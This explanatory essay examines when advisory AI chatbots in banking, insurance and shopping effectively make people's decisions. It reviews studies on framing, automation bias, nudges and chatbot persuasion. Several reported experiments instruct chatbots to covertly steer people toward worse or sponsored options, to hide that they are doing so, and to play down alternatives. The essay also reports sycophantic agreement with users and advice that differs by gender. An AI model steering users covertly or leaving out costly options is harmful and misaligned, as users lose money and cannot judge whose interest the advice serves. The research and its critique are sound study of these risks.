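# When an advisory AI agent becomes a de facto decision maker

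## What separates advising from deciding

An advisory AI agent is a conversational system that its operator describes as informing or recommending, not deciding. Banks, insurers and public agencies can offer such an agent to people seeking loans, insurance or benefits, or to the staff who handle their requests. The customer, claimant or official formally makes the choice, but sometimes the outcome in practice follows the agent's output, which makes the agent the de facto decision maker. Two older fields help identify these cases. Human-factors research covers how people work with machines that are usually right, and behavioural economics covers how the presentation of a choice changes what people choose.

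### A loan conversation with no false sentence in it

Suppose Dana's boiler has failed and a new one costs £3,000. She tells the assistant in her bank's app about the boiler, mentions that she receives a disability benefit and can spare about £150 a month, and asks what she can do. The assistant replies that the bank's lowest monthly payment on £3,000 is £70, over five years, and that the money can arrive today. It adds that there is also a two-year plan at £137 a month, and that most customers who borrow this amount take the five-year plan. It tells her the choice is hers, and a button under the reply opens an application.

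All of that is true. But sixty payments of £70 come to £4,200, and twenty-four payments of £137 come to £3,288. The bank also offers an interest-free hardship loan to people on certain benefits, including Dana's, at £125 a month for two years, or £3,000 in total. Dana would have to phone a separate team to get it. She presses the button instead and pays £1,200 more than she would have with the hardship loan.

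Part of this is framing, which means changing a choice by how the same facts are worded, ordered or emphasised. The assistant gave prices per month and put the smallest one first. Part is routing, which means changing an outcome by where the agent sends a person: a product, a form, a queue, a human or nowhere. Dana's button led to the five-year form and not to the hardship team. The costliest part is omission, which means leaving out an option, a cost or a right. The hardship loan never came up, and neither did the £4,200. (The categories overlap a little. Quoting a price per month is framing; never giving the total is omission.)

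Steering is moving people toward one outcome by any of these means, whether or not anyone intended it. The steering effect measures its size as the share of people who choose an option when the agent favours it, minus the share who choose that option when the agent favours the alternative. If 60 in 100 customers take the five-year plan when the assistant favours it and 35 in 100 take it when the assistant favours the two-year plan, the steering effect is 25 percentage points. For at least 25 of every 100 customers, the choice of plan then depends on which one the assistant favoured. The number may be higher, because customers who move away from the favoured plan offset some of those who move toward it.

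### A test for de facto decisions

A practical test has two parts. Would the outcome have differed had the agent said something else? And was anyone likely to notice?

The answer to the first question is probably yes for Dana, because she could afford £125 a month and had no reason to prefer the more expensive loan. Nobody can rerun her afternoon to check, so the answer for a single person remains a judgement. The steering effect matters because an experiment can answer the question for a group.

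The second question is needed because influence alone is too common to separate advising from deciding. A friend who recommends a restaurant also influences where people eat, but the diner sees other restaurants on the way and can tell afterwards whether the meal was bad. Dana sees only one conversation and has no second quote to compare. The bank's records show a completed application and no complaint, and a compliance officer who checked the transcript for false statements would find none.

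The test does not depend on whether the outcome is bad. If the assistant had sent Dana to the hardship team and she had gone without checking, she would have been lucky that the advice was good, but the assistant would have settled the matter just as much.

The test also doesn't depend on anyone's intent, and the same transcript could have different causes. A product manager may have deliberately influenced customers by telling the assistant to promote the five-year plan. The bank may have tuned the assistant to produce completed applications, which led it to emphasize small monthly figures, although nobody asked it to sell more expensive loans. Or the page on hardship loans may have been missing from the documents the assistant searches, without anyone having decided to leave it out. Pilli and Nallur (2026) point out in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models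 in Conversational Settings* that even a random or careless presentation of options affects the person choosing. Some option has to come first, for example. An operator's honest denial of any intention to steer therefore doesn't show that the agent has no steering effect.

### Automation bias

Unlike Dana, a staff member who reads an agent's summary before approving a claim is expected to check it. They may not do so, however, and the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

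The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people who work with automated aids come to use the machine's cue in place of looking for information themselves. Two kinds of error follow. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. (This second term describes the person's mistake. Omission by an agent, as with the hardship loan, is one way to cause it.)

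Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored better. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed some of its recommendations even though these contradicted their training and other instruments that were entirely correct. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research that followed and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

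That last conclusion is a problem for anyone who relies on a line such as "the choice is yours", since that line is an instruction. Still, a cockpit differs greatly from a benefits office. Pilots watch several systems at once under time pressure, but they have other gauges to consult, while a customer like Dana has nothing else to check the AI's advice against. A caseworker may have more time and a file to read, so experiments on bank staff and caseworkers are better evidence for those jobs.

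### How large are the effects of presentation?

A nudge alters behaviour by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or changing their cost much. Framing can be a nudge, and so can a default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. The results of hundreds of nudge trials give a scale for judging a chatbot's effect on behaviour, but researchers disagree about what that scale is.

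*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.45. The researchers later revised about 50 of the effect sizes and dropped a few from a retracted study, as erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3* recounts, and the corrected average is 0.43, with a 95 percent interval from 0.38 to 0.48. Here *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.43 means that a random member of the nudged group scores higher than a random member of the comparison group about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if nudging had no effect.

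However, journals are more likely to publish positive results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how a study's result affects its chance of publication and how much small, noisy studies tend to report larger effects. Their adjusted average effect is 0.04. The data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, so the title is accurate for the literature as a whole, though finding no evidence of an average effect is weaker than finding evidence that there is none.

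The breakdown by type of nudge is more useful here than the average. Nudges that change the information people see, which is roughly what framing does, have a corrected effect of 0.00, with strong evidence against an average effect. Nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, have an estimated effect of 0.12, but the evidence is inconclusive. If that carries over to conversation, Dana's button may have mattered more than the assistant's wording.

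Maier and colleagues also put the average effect of nudges on financial decisions at 0.00, and finance is the one domain where they found no evidence that effects vary between studies. Taken literally, this would mean that no nudge changes financial choices. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) do not believe this. In *Meaningless Means #1*, they note that it would give a default that places drivers in one kind of car insurance the same zero effect as a reminder to borrowers about an honour code. They are right to be suspicious, because an average of zero over such different interventions is a poor guide to any one of them. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, had also found framing effects in hypothetical insurance purchases and gave examples from insurance markets suggesting that real buyers show them too.

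A newer objection to the near-zero average is that the correction models assume a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread of true effects (Replication Index, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, 2026). Ninety-one percent of the published estimates are positive. A bell curve centred near zero can fit them only if a great many negative results went unpublished, whereas a lopsided curve, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would fit without that assumption. Using only the positive half of the fitted curves, Replication Index gets averages of 0.26 and 0.44.

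Those two numbers show that the effects of nudges vary a lot, not that a nudge picked in advance will work, since any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half with a positive average. But an operator can test nudges before choosing one. A bank, for example, can try twenty versions of an assistant's reply and keep the one that leads to the most completed applications. The average of the curve's upper half is then closer to the effect the bank can expect than the overall average is.

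Government trials avoid most of the publication problem. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, and analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. On their blog, Data Colada, Simmons and his co-authors show that removing one paper lowers the 8.7-point average to 6.4. That paper reported that telling shoppers organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones tripled the organic share, from 25 to 76 percent.

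The 1.4-point figure is the most trustworthy of these, but it covers only letters, emails and the like. The earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), *RCTs to Scale*, explains that the main analysis leaves out changes of default, which the units could rarely make and which tend to have larger effects. DellaVigna and Linos call 1.4 points a likely lower bound for what behavioural science can do, partly because of this omission and partly because an organisation can adopt the best version from each trial.

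The measured effects of defaults are indeed larger. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in which researchers summarize their own meta-analysis, covers 58 studies with 73,675 participants and reports an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. Where there were two options, people chose the preselected one 27 percent more often. Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a sign of what the designer thought they should choose. An agent that recommends a loan gives that sign openly. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) is otherwise sceptical of nudges but makes an exception for defaults.

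The effect of even a strong default can fade. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied automatic enrolment in nine American workplace pension plans and found that it raised long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Workers changed jobs and withdrew their balances, and many opted out of automatic increases. These savers had years to undo the default, whereas someone who has signed a five-year loan or missed the deadline for a claim has fewer chances to reverse the outcome.

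These results need one more adjustment before they can be compared with a chatbot experiment. A nudge trial usually compares a push with no push, whereas a steering effect compares pushes in opposite directions, so the steering effect is twice as large if both pushes are equally strong. An agent that pushed only as hard as a government letter would therefore have a steering effect of about 3 points.

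### Choice biases in conversation with a chatbot

Nearly all of that evidence comes from letters, forms, menus and web pages. Pilli and Nallur tested whether two classic biases also appear in a chat. They recruited 1,648 people online, and a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each person one of six standard choice problems. Three problems tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, the preference for the option described as the current arrangement.

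Before the problem, the chatbot made one of two kinds of small talk. In the simple version, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding version, it described four artists, banks or apps in terms of one another (for example, the third has half the pay of the first), asked for comparisons, and told the person to memorise the fourth. People rated the demanding version as clearly harder work.

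Pilli and Nallur report the bias as Cohen's *h*, a distance between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The percentage points below are a rough conversion that assumes choices split evenly around one half.

| Problem | What differed between groups | After simple chat | After demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue from a tunnel | "25 saved" or "75 die" | 0.21 (10 points) | 0.73 (36 points), significant |
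| Choice of restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 (14 points) | 0.14 (7 points) |
| Car or public transport | Note on emissions shown or not | 0.23 (11 points) | 0.57 (28 points), significant |
| Road-safety budget | Which split is the current one | 0.78 (38 points), significant | 0.79 (39 points), significant |
| Inherited investment | Which company already holds the money | 0.08 (4 points) | 0.04 (2 points) |
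| College job | Which job the person already has | 0.46 (23 points), significant | 0.58 (28 points), significant |

Four of the six problems therefore showed a bias, two of them only after the demanding chat. The status quo results are the sturdiest, and they matter for any agent that opens with "you are currently on this plan". The transport problem is really a test of omission, since one group saw a sentence that the other did not. (The sentence was not even right. It equated 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day with more than 21,700 kg a year; 9 kg a day is about 3,300.)

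Pilli and Nallur also conclude that a tiring conversation strengthens the effect of framing. This would matter because applications for credit and benefits are tiring, but their numbers do not quite support it. The framing study had 548 people across three problems and four conditions, or about 45 in each cell. At that size, the 95 percent interval around *h* should be roughly plus or minus 0.41. The printed intervals are half as wide, and the test for the effect of tiredness appears to use them. With the wider intervals, the gap between the simple and the demanding chat is about 1.8 standard errors in the tunnel problem and 1.1 in the transport problem, both short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The effect may well be real, but confirming it would take a bigger sample.

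A second part of the study tested how well language models could predict each person's choice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, predicted 62 percent of choices correctly on the investment problem when given the person's demographic details, and 76 percent when also given the preceding chat. Pilli and Nallur warn that someone could use such predictions to find people who are easy to sway. This is less alarming for now because accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the participants' replies with random text, so the predictions depended little on what people had written.

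People showed no bias on the inherited investment problem, the one closest to Dana's. That offers only a little reassurance about money decisions. With about 60 people in a cell, an effect of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected, and the original pen-and-paper version had given only a weak result. The money was also imaginary, and the chatbot only described the two companies and asked for a choice, without recommending either.

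## An experiment in which a chatbot promotes the worse of two index funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), unlike in Pilli and Nallur's study, the chatbot made recommendations and participants' pay depended on how their investments turned out. One option was always better, so choosing the other was a mistake and not a matter of taste. The experiment concerns investments, not credit, insurance or benefits.

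### Two fees and one right answer

An index fund follows a market index, so two funds that follow the same index differ mainly in what they charge. Each investor in the experiment paid a fixed amount into a fund in each of six periods and chose between two providers, A and B, whose funds followed the same invented index. Both providers took a fixed order commission out of every payment and charged a management fee, a percentage of the fund's value at the end. A had the lower commission and B the lower management fee.

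This looks like a trade-off whose answer depends on the market, but it isn't one. If $x$ is the payment per period, $\beta$ the order commission and $\alpha$ the management fee, the investor ends up with

$$R = (x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\,G$$

where $G$ is the final value of investing one unit in every period. $G$ depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers. A boom makes it large and a crash makes it small, but neither can change which provider leaves the investor with more. A is better when $(x-\beta_A)(1-\alpha_A)$ is greater than $(x-\beta_B)(1-\alpha_B)$, and solving for $x$ gives

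$$x < \bar{x} = \frac{\beta_B(1-\alpha_B)-\beta_A(1-\alpha_A)}{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$$

An option is dominated if another option leaves the chooser better off in every possible circumstance. B is dominated for anyone who invests less than the threshold $\bar{x}$, and A is dominated for anyone who invests more.

For example, if A charges a 3 percent management fee and a commission of 1, and B charges a 1 percent management fee and a commission of 2, the threshold is (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.97) / 0.02, or 50.5. Someone who invests 40 per period keeps 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 of each payment with A and 38 × 0.99 = 37.62 with B, before any growth, so A is better. Someone who invests 100 keeps 96.03 with A and 97.02 with B, so B is better. B's higher commission is fixed, so on larger payments its lower percentage fee more than makes up for it.

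The actual fees in the experiment were higher. Fund A charged 9 percent plus a commission of 2, and fund B charged 3 percent plus a commission of 6, so the threshold was about 66.7.

People in the experiment had little reason to check the advice carefully, because picking the wrong provider cost them only a few pence. An investor who paid in 100 per period lost about 2 percent of the fund, or roughly 6 pence at the experiment's exchange rate and average market growth. No investor could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. Fee differences of a couple of percent are realistic, but over decades of saving they add up to a lot.

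### The advisers

In each period, investors had 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, and first decided how much of it to put into the fund. After that, they saw the exact fees and, in most groups, chatted with an adviser. Because the amount was already fixed, Greubel and colleagues knew which provider was better for each person before anyone received advice.

Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 chatted with an AI adviser built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The paper's term for this chatbot, "neutral", describes only its label. It was instructed to "subtly steer" undecided people towards a randomly drawn provider and never to mention this commitment. A further 600 investors used the same chatbot, labelled as their own bank's adviser. They knew that another participant, who stood in for the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not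 the size of the bonus or which provider would trigger it.

In the fourth group, 600 investors chatted with lay advisers, other participants who were not required to have any expertise. The adviser earned £2.50, the same bonus as the bank participant's, if the investor chose the randomly assigned provider. A smaller exploratory group paired 200 investors with 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers.

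The final sample, including the advisers and the bank participants, was 3,700 people recruited through the online platform Prolific in April and May 2026. They earned £4.46 on average, including £2.50 for taking part.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-5 mini could solve the problem. When asked only to name the better provider, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 trials. So when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, it was following its instructions rather than miscalculating.

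### How far investors followed

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better provider. The table gives the corresponding percentages for the groups with an adviser. The last column is the steering effect, in percentage points.

| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral label | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, bank label | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
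| Lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Working financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Its steering effect was more than fifteen times the roughly 3 points that a push as strong as a government letter would produce. This took little conversation, as investors most often sent a single message and the chatbot's instructions limited each reply to three short sentences.

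The chatbot made the de facto decision, under the two-part test, for at least 53 of every 100 investors. Few of them seem to have noticed anything wrong. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at an average of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

The bank chatbot swayed investors more than the lay advisers did in both directions. The share of investors choosing the better fund was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the lay advisers when each promoted that fund, and 13.6 points lower when each promoted the worse one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ranking in a quiz where paid people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to guide quiz takers to the right or the wrong one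 of two answers. The chatbot's lead over working financial advisers is less certain. The steering effect was about 10 points larger for the two chatbots combined, but only about 100 investors received the professionals' advice in each direction, so the difference is around 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Greubel and colleagues ran the groups one after another, and the groups differed in makeup, which weakens all the comparisons between them. About 38 percent of the no-advice group came from Africa, for example, against 16 percent of the investors with a lay adviser. Adjusting for such differences barely changes the results. The steering effects are more reliable because the provider the adviser promoted was chosen at random within each group.

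### The bank label

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to distrust a chatbot whose owner might profit from their choice, but they found no sign of this. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the bank label increased correct choices by only 0.8 points (95 percent interval about −7 to +9), so the label could still have a modest protective effect but not a large one.

However, the disclosure was weak. Investors learned that the bank might gain from their choice, but not which choice would benefit it, so they could not tell which way to correct for this. A notice such as "we earn more if you pick A" might work better, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

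### Who was easiest to steer

Without advice, 88 percent of investors who put in 67 or more per period correctly chose B. Among those who put in less, for whom A was the right answer, only 28 percent chose correctly and the other 72 percent chose B. Although the first group scored higher on financial literacy, most people in both groups probably just picked the fund with the lower management fee, which happened to be correct for the larger investors.

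The chatbot had a much bigger effect when it promoted A than when it promoted B. Promoting B raised the share choosing it by only 6 to 12 points, since most people were going to choose B anyway. Promoting A cut correct choices among the larger investors from 88 to 48 percent. Among the smaller investors, it raised correct choices from 28 to 74 percent under the neutral label and to 86 percent under the bank label.

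Greubel and colleagues take the larger investors' fall to 48 percent as a reason to doubt that financial literacy protects people from biased advice. They may be right, but people who are correct by rule of thumb are not a good test of this, because they are presumably easier to talk out of their answer than people who have done the calculation themselves. A better test would use investors who could explain why their provider was cheaper.

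### What the transcripts explain

Across all the chats, investors chose the promoted provider about 10 percentage points more often when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human. They didn't send the AI more messages than they sent the human advisers. The AI talked about fees more often (in 91 percent of chats, against 81 percent for humans), while humans more often brought up other matters such as returns, although both funds followed the same index. But the gap in investors' choices hardly changes when the researchers account for the types of argument used, and it grows slightly when they account for length, tone and readability.

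They then had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each transcript from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. AI advice averaged 6.2 and human advice 4.7. In the 1,644 chats with complete language measures, the gap between AI and human advisers was 12 points. Accounting for the persuasiveness score reduced the gap to 2 points, and also accounting for the language measures raised it to 6.

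This explains less than it seems to. The model that rated the chats had also given the advice in 60 percent of them, although Greubel and colleagues got similar results with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company. A bigger problem is that the score mostly shows that persuasive messages persuade people, not what made them persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, so some of the gap may come from a belief that machines are good at arithmetic, which is correct for this task.

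### A donation experiment in which advice made no difference

In another experiment, by contrast, AI advice had no clear effect on people's decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The average was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet people rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure.

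The result is less of a contradiction than it looks, partly because it is imprecise. The interval for AI advice against no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and £10 is a third of the average donation. More importantly, the AI was not given a position to promote. Its instructions contained a description of the decision and a request to stay on topic. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90, so there was little reason to expect the two kinds of advice to produce different donations.

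When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the same model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it adapted to the user instead, and 87 percent of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47 percent of the human advisers. The choice a model makes when asked directly is therefore a poor guide to the advice it will give.

### Task, values or instructions?

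The fund and donation experiments differ in at least four ways. Choosing a fund takes a calculation, has a right answer, and involves no moral values, and the adviser in the fund experiment had instructions to promote one of the options. Comparing the two experiments doesn't show which of these differences matter.

The first three don't seem to be enough. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, ranging from forecasting the stock market to sharing money with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Still, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This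 effect didn't differ significantly between tasks with and without a right answer, between moral and non-moral tasks, or between simple and complex ones. Thirty tasks are too few to detect small differences, but if values made people immune to chatbots, some sign of it should have appeared.

Their result also suggests a second interpretation of the null result on donations. If a chatbot leads generous people to give less and stingy people to give more, the average can stay the same even though many individuals have changed their minds. A measure of the steering effect can also miss changes that cancel out in this way.

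The instruction to persuade looks more important. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested its effect directly in the second of three studies. People rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance predicts the market, on a scale from −100 to 100. Some then talked with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about the misconception they held most strongly. When GPT-4o was told to correct the misconception, agreement fell by 49 points more than in a group that did an unrelated task. When it was told only to discuss the misconception, agreement did not change on average.

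Here too, the average does not show how many people got worse. In the discussion-only group, 28 percent of people moved at least 5 points further into their misconception, compared with 11 percent after the unrelated task. One likely reason is that GPT-4o sometimes agreed with the misconceptions when Ross and colleagues asked for its view. A bank that launches a friendly chatbot to talk about money, without instructing it to correct mistakes, could leave some customers more wrong than before.

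The 49-point figure is probably a bit high, because the researchers excluded 24 percent of the people in the correction group, many more than in the other groups. But even if none of those people had changed their minds, the effect would be about 37 points. In the other two studies, corrections still had an effect ten days later, and explanations pitched below a person's financial knowledge worked much less well than ones that matched it. All three studies measured beliefs, so it is unknown whether people then invest differently.

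Chatbots instructed to persuade also shift people's preferences on questions of values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans talked to a chatbot about defence spending and rated their preferred level on an 8-point scale before and after. Preferences rose by 0.18 points with a chatbot that argued for more spending and fell by 0.44 with one that argued for less. The difference of about 0.6 points is clearly significant and equals roughly half a standard deviation of the changes. However, preferences also fell by 0.25 points with a neutral chatbot, which was not significantly different from the fall with the chatbot that argued for less.

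Wise and colleagues tested one-sided but truthful argument, which combines framing with omission. The instructions told the two partisan chatbots to "persuasively convince the user", and the chatbots raised different considerations, such as schools and healthcare for one and jobs and technology for the other. The paper's conclusion that framing alone is enough to sway people, which rests on the chatbots having used no false information, is therefore too strong.

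The paper also reports a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot that opposed their values, but its data give this little support. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for less, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals, 11 percent lowered their preference after hearing the case for more spending, and 13 percent did so after talking to the neutral chatbot. Most of the liberals counted as showing the effect didn't change their preference.

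Together, these studies suggest that a chatbot can influence people on questions of fact and value, and that it pushes them in one direction mainly when someone has told it to. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't establish this firmly. A simple check would be an experiment that gives the donation adviser a target amount.

Advice can also be slanted when nobody has instructed the model to slant it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment with Korean participants, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o received the same table of eleven products, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios. An operator that switched from one model to the other would change its customers' advice without intending to. The slant can also be useful. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues calculate that following GPT-5.2's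 advice would bring people closer to what economists usually recommend, including larger savings buffers and fewer shares as they age. But the model recommended different equity allocations to men and women, and a third of that difference remained when the questions were identical except for the gender label.

### Loans and insurance

No one appears to have published a comparable experiment on loans, although people can already shop for them by chat. The credit bureau Experian launched personal-loan shopping inside ChatGPT in June 2026 and a credit-card app in August, according to PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit*. Habit Weekly's *AI's Role in Our Financial Choices* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Australians could pick a credit card themselves or let their bank's AI do it, but it examined whether people would hand over the decision, not whether the AI could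 steer them.

For insurance, the nearest evidence comes from tools that are not chatbots. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied an AI tool for experts who help people choose health plans. A separate randomised trial gave people personalised information about prescription-drug plans, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. The information made them more likely to switch plans and to pick one that lowered their spending on drugs, and the effect was stronger when it came with a recommendation. The trial had no group in which the algorithm favoured a worse plan, so it did not measure how badly such advice could mislead people.

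## Experiments with chatbots that favour sponsored products

The chatbot in the fund experiment promoted a provider that the researchers had drawn at random. A commercial operator is more likely to promote whatever earns it the most, which researchers have studied mainly in shopping. In an early demonstration, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. It described two products and subtly favoured one of them. The steering effect on people's hypothetical purchases was about 36 percentage points. Around 61 percent noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them, and the effect in that group was smaller but still significant.

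### Choosing a book from a partly sponsored catalogue

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave a larger choice of products to participants, who expected to receive the one they picked. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

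There were five groups:

- **Search with placement.** People used an ordinary search page with ten results, and the two sponsored books came first. Nothing identified them as sponsored.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot found five books at a time and showed them in a row, with the sponsored one first. It described all five neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
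- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot had the same aim, but people got a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and each of these carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each person in a chat group talked to one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The table gives percentages of each group.

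| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4 | 11.7 | 33.1 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8 | 10.7 | 30.3 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5 | 39.9 | 38.7 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 38.2 |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books added another 34.4 points. Since 20 percent would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, this chatbot changed the choice of at least 41 in every 100 people.

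That figure compares promotion with no promotion, whereas a steering effect compares promoting one product with promoting another. Someone choosing from a single set of five books would pick a given book about 61 percent of the time when the chatbot promoted it and about 10 percent of the time when it promoted one of the other four. The difference of 51 points is close to the 53 points in the fund experiment.

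Placement had a weak effect, which is surprising because the research on nudges suggested that Dana's button might matter more than her assistant's wording. But people shown a row of books still have to choose one, so first place in the row is not a default. A button that opens one application form is closer to a default, and none of the five groups had anything like it.

The experiment also didn't include a search page with persuasive descriptions, so it's hard to say how much of the 34 points came from conversation and how much from good advertising copy that would have worked just as well on a web page.

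### How the chatbots promoted the books

Salvi and colleagues had three newer models label the persuasive techniques in the transcripts, and checked a sample of those labels against their own. In the openly persuasive chats, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and wrote 67 more words about each one. Demonstrably false claims were rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, but plausible claims that were impossible to check were 43 points more common.

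The chatbots also played down the other books. They added caveats or warnings to these 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. The caveats are a form of framing, while the flat descriptions are partly omission because they leave out why the book might appeal to the reader.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. People chose a sponsored book more often when the caveats were more heavily weighted against the alternatives, whereas the amount of praise made no detectable difference. However, the chatbots praised the sponsored books more than the alternatives in nearly every conversation, which left very few conversations for comparison. The chatbots also chose their own techniques and may have used more caveats with people who were already easier to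 persuade.

### The choice between the book and a dollar

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept it did not differ significantly between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. The result makes a large drop in satisfaction unlikely. But most people in every group preferred $1 to a book that cost about $7, so few of them can have cared much about which book they had picked.

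The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after the openly persuasive chat, 26 now took the dollar. In the search group, 10 of about 133 did. Most people in both groups still kept their book, but the share who switched was about twice as high after the persuasive chat.

The persuaded readers were no worse off, because choosing a book is a matter of taste and the sponsored books were as good as the rest.

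### Labels and concealment

The bank label in the fund experiment told investors that the bank might profit, but not from which choice. Salvi and colleagues' label filled that gap by marking every promoted book, and it still achieved little. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than without the label, with a 95 percent interval from 15 points lower to 4 points higher. Even at the favourable end of that range, 46 percent would have chosen a sponsored book. (The researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single randomised experiment.)

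Readers also had little reason to act on the label, because a sponsored book cost them nothing extra. Borrowers might pay more attention to a label on a loan they knew was more expensive.

Only 40 percent of the labelled group reported any bias or promotional steering, although all of them had received a warning. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly declared promotion doesn't count as bias.

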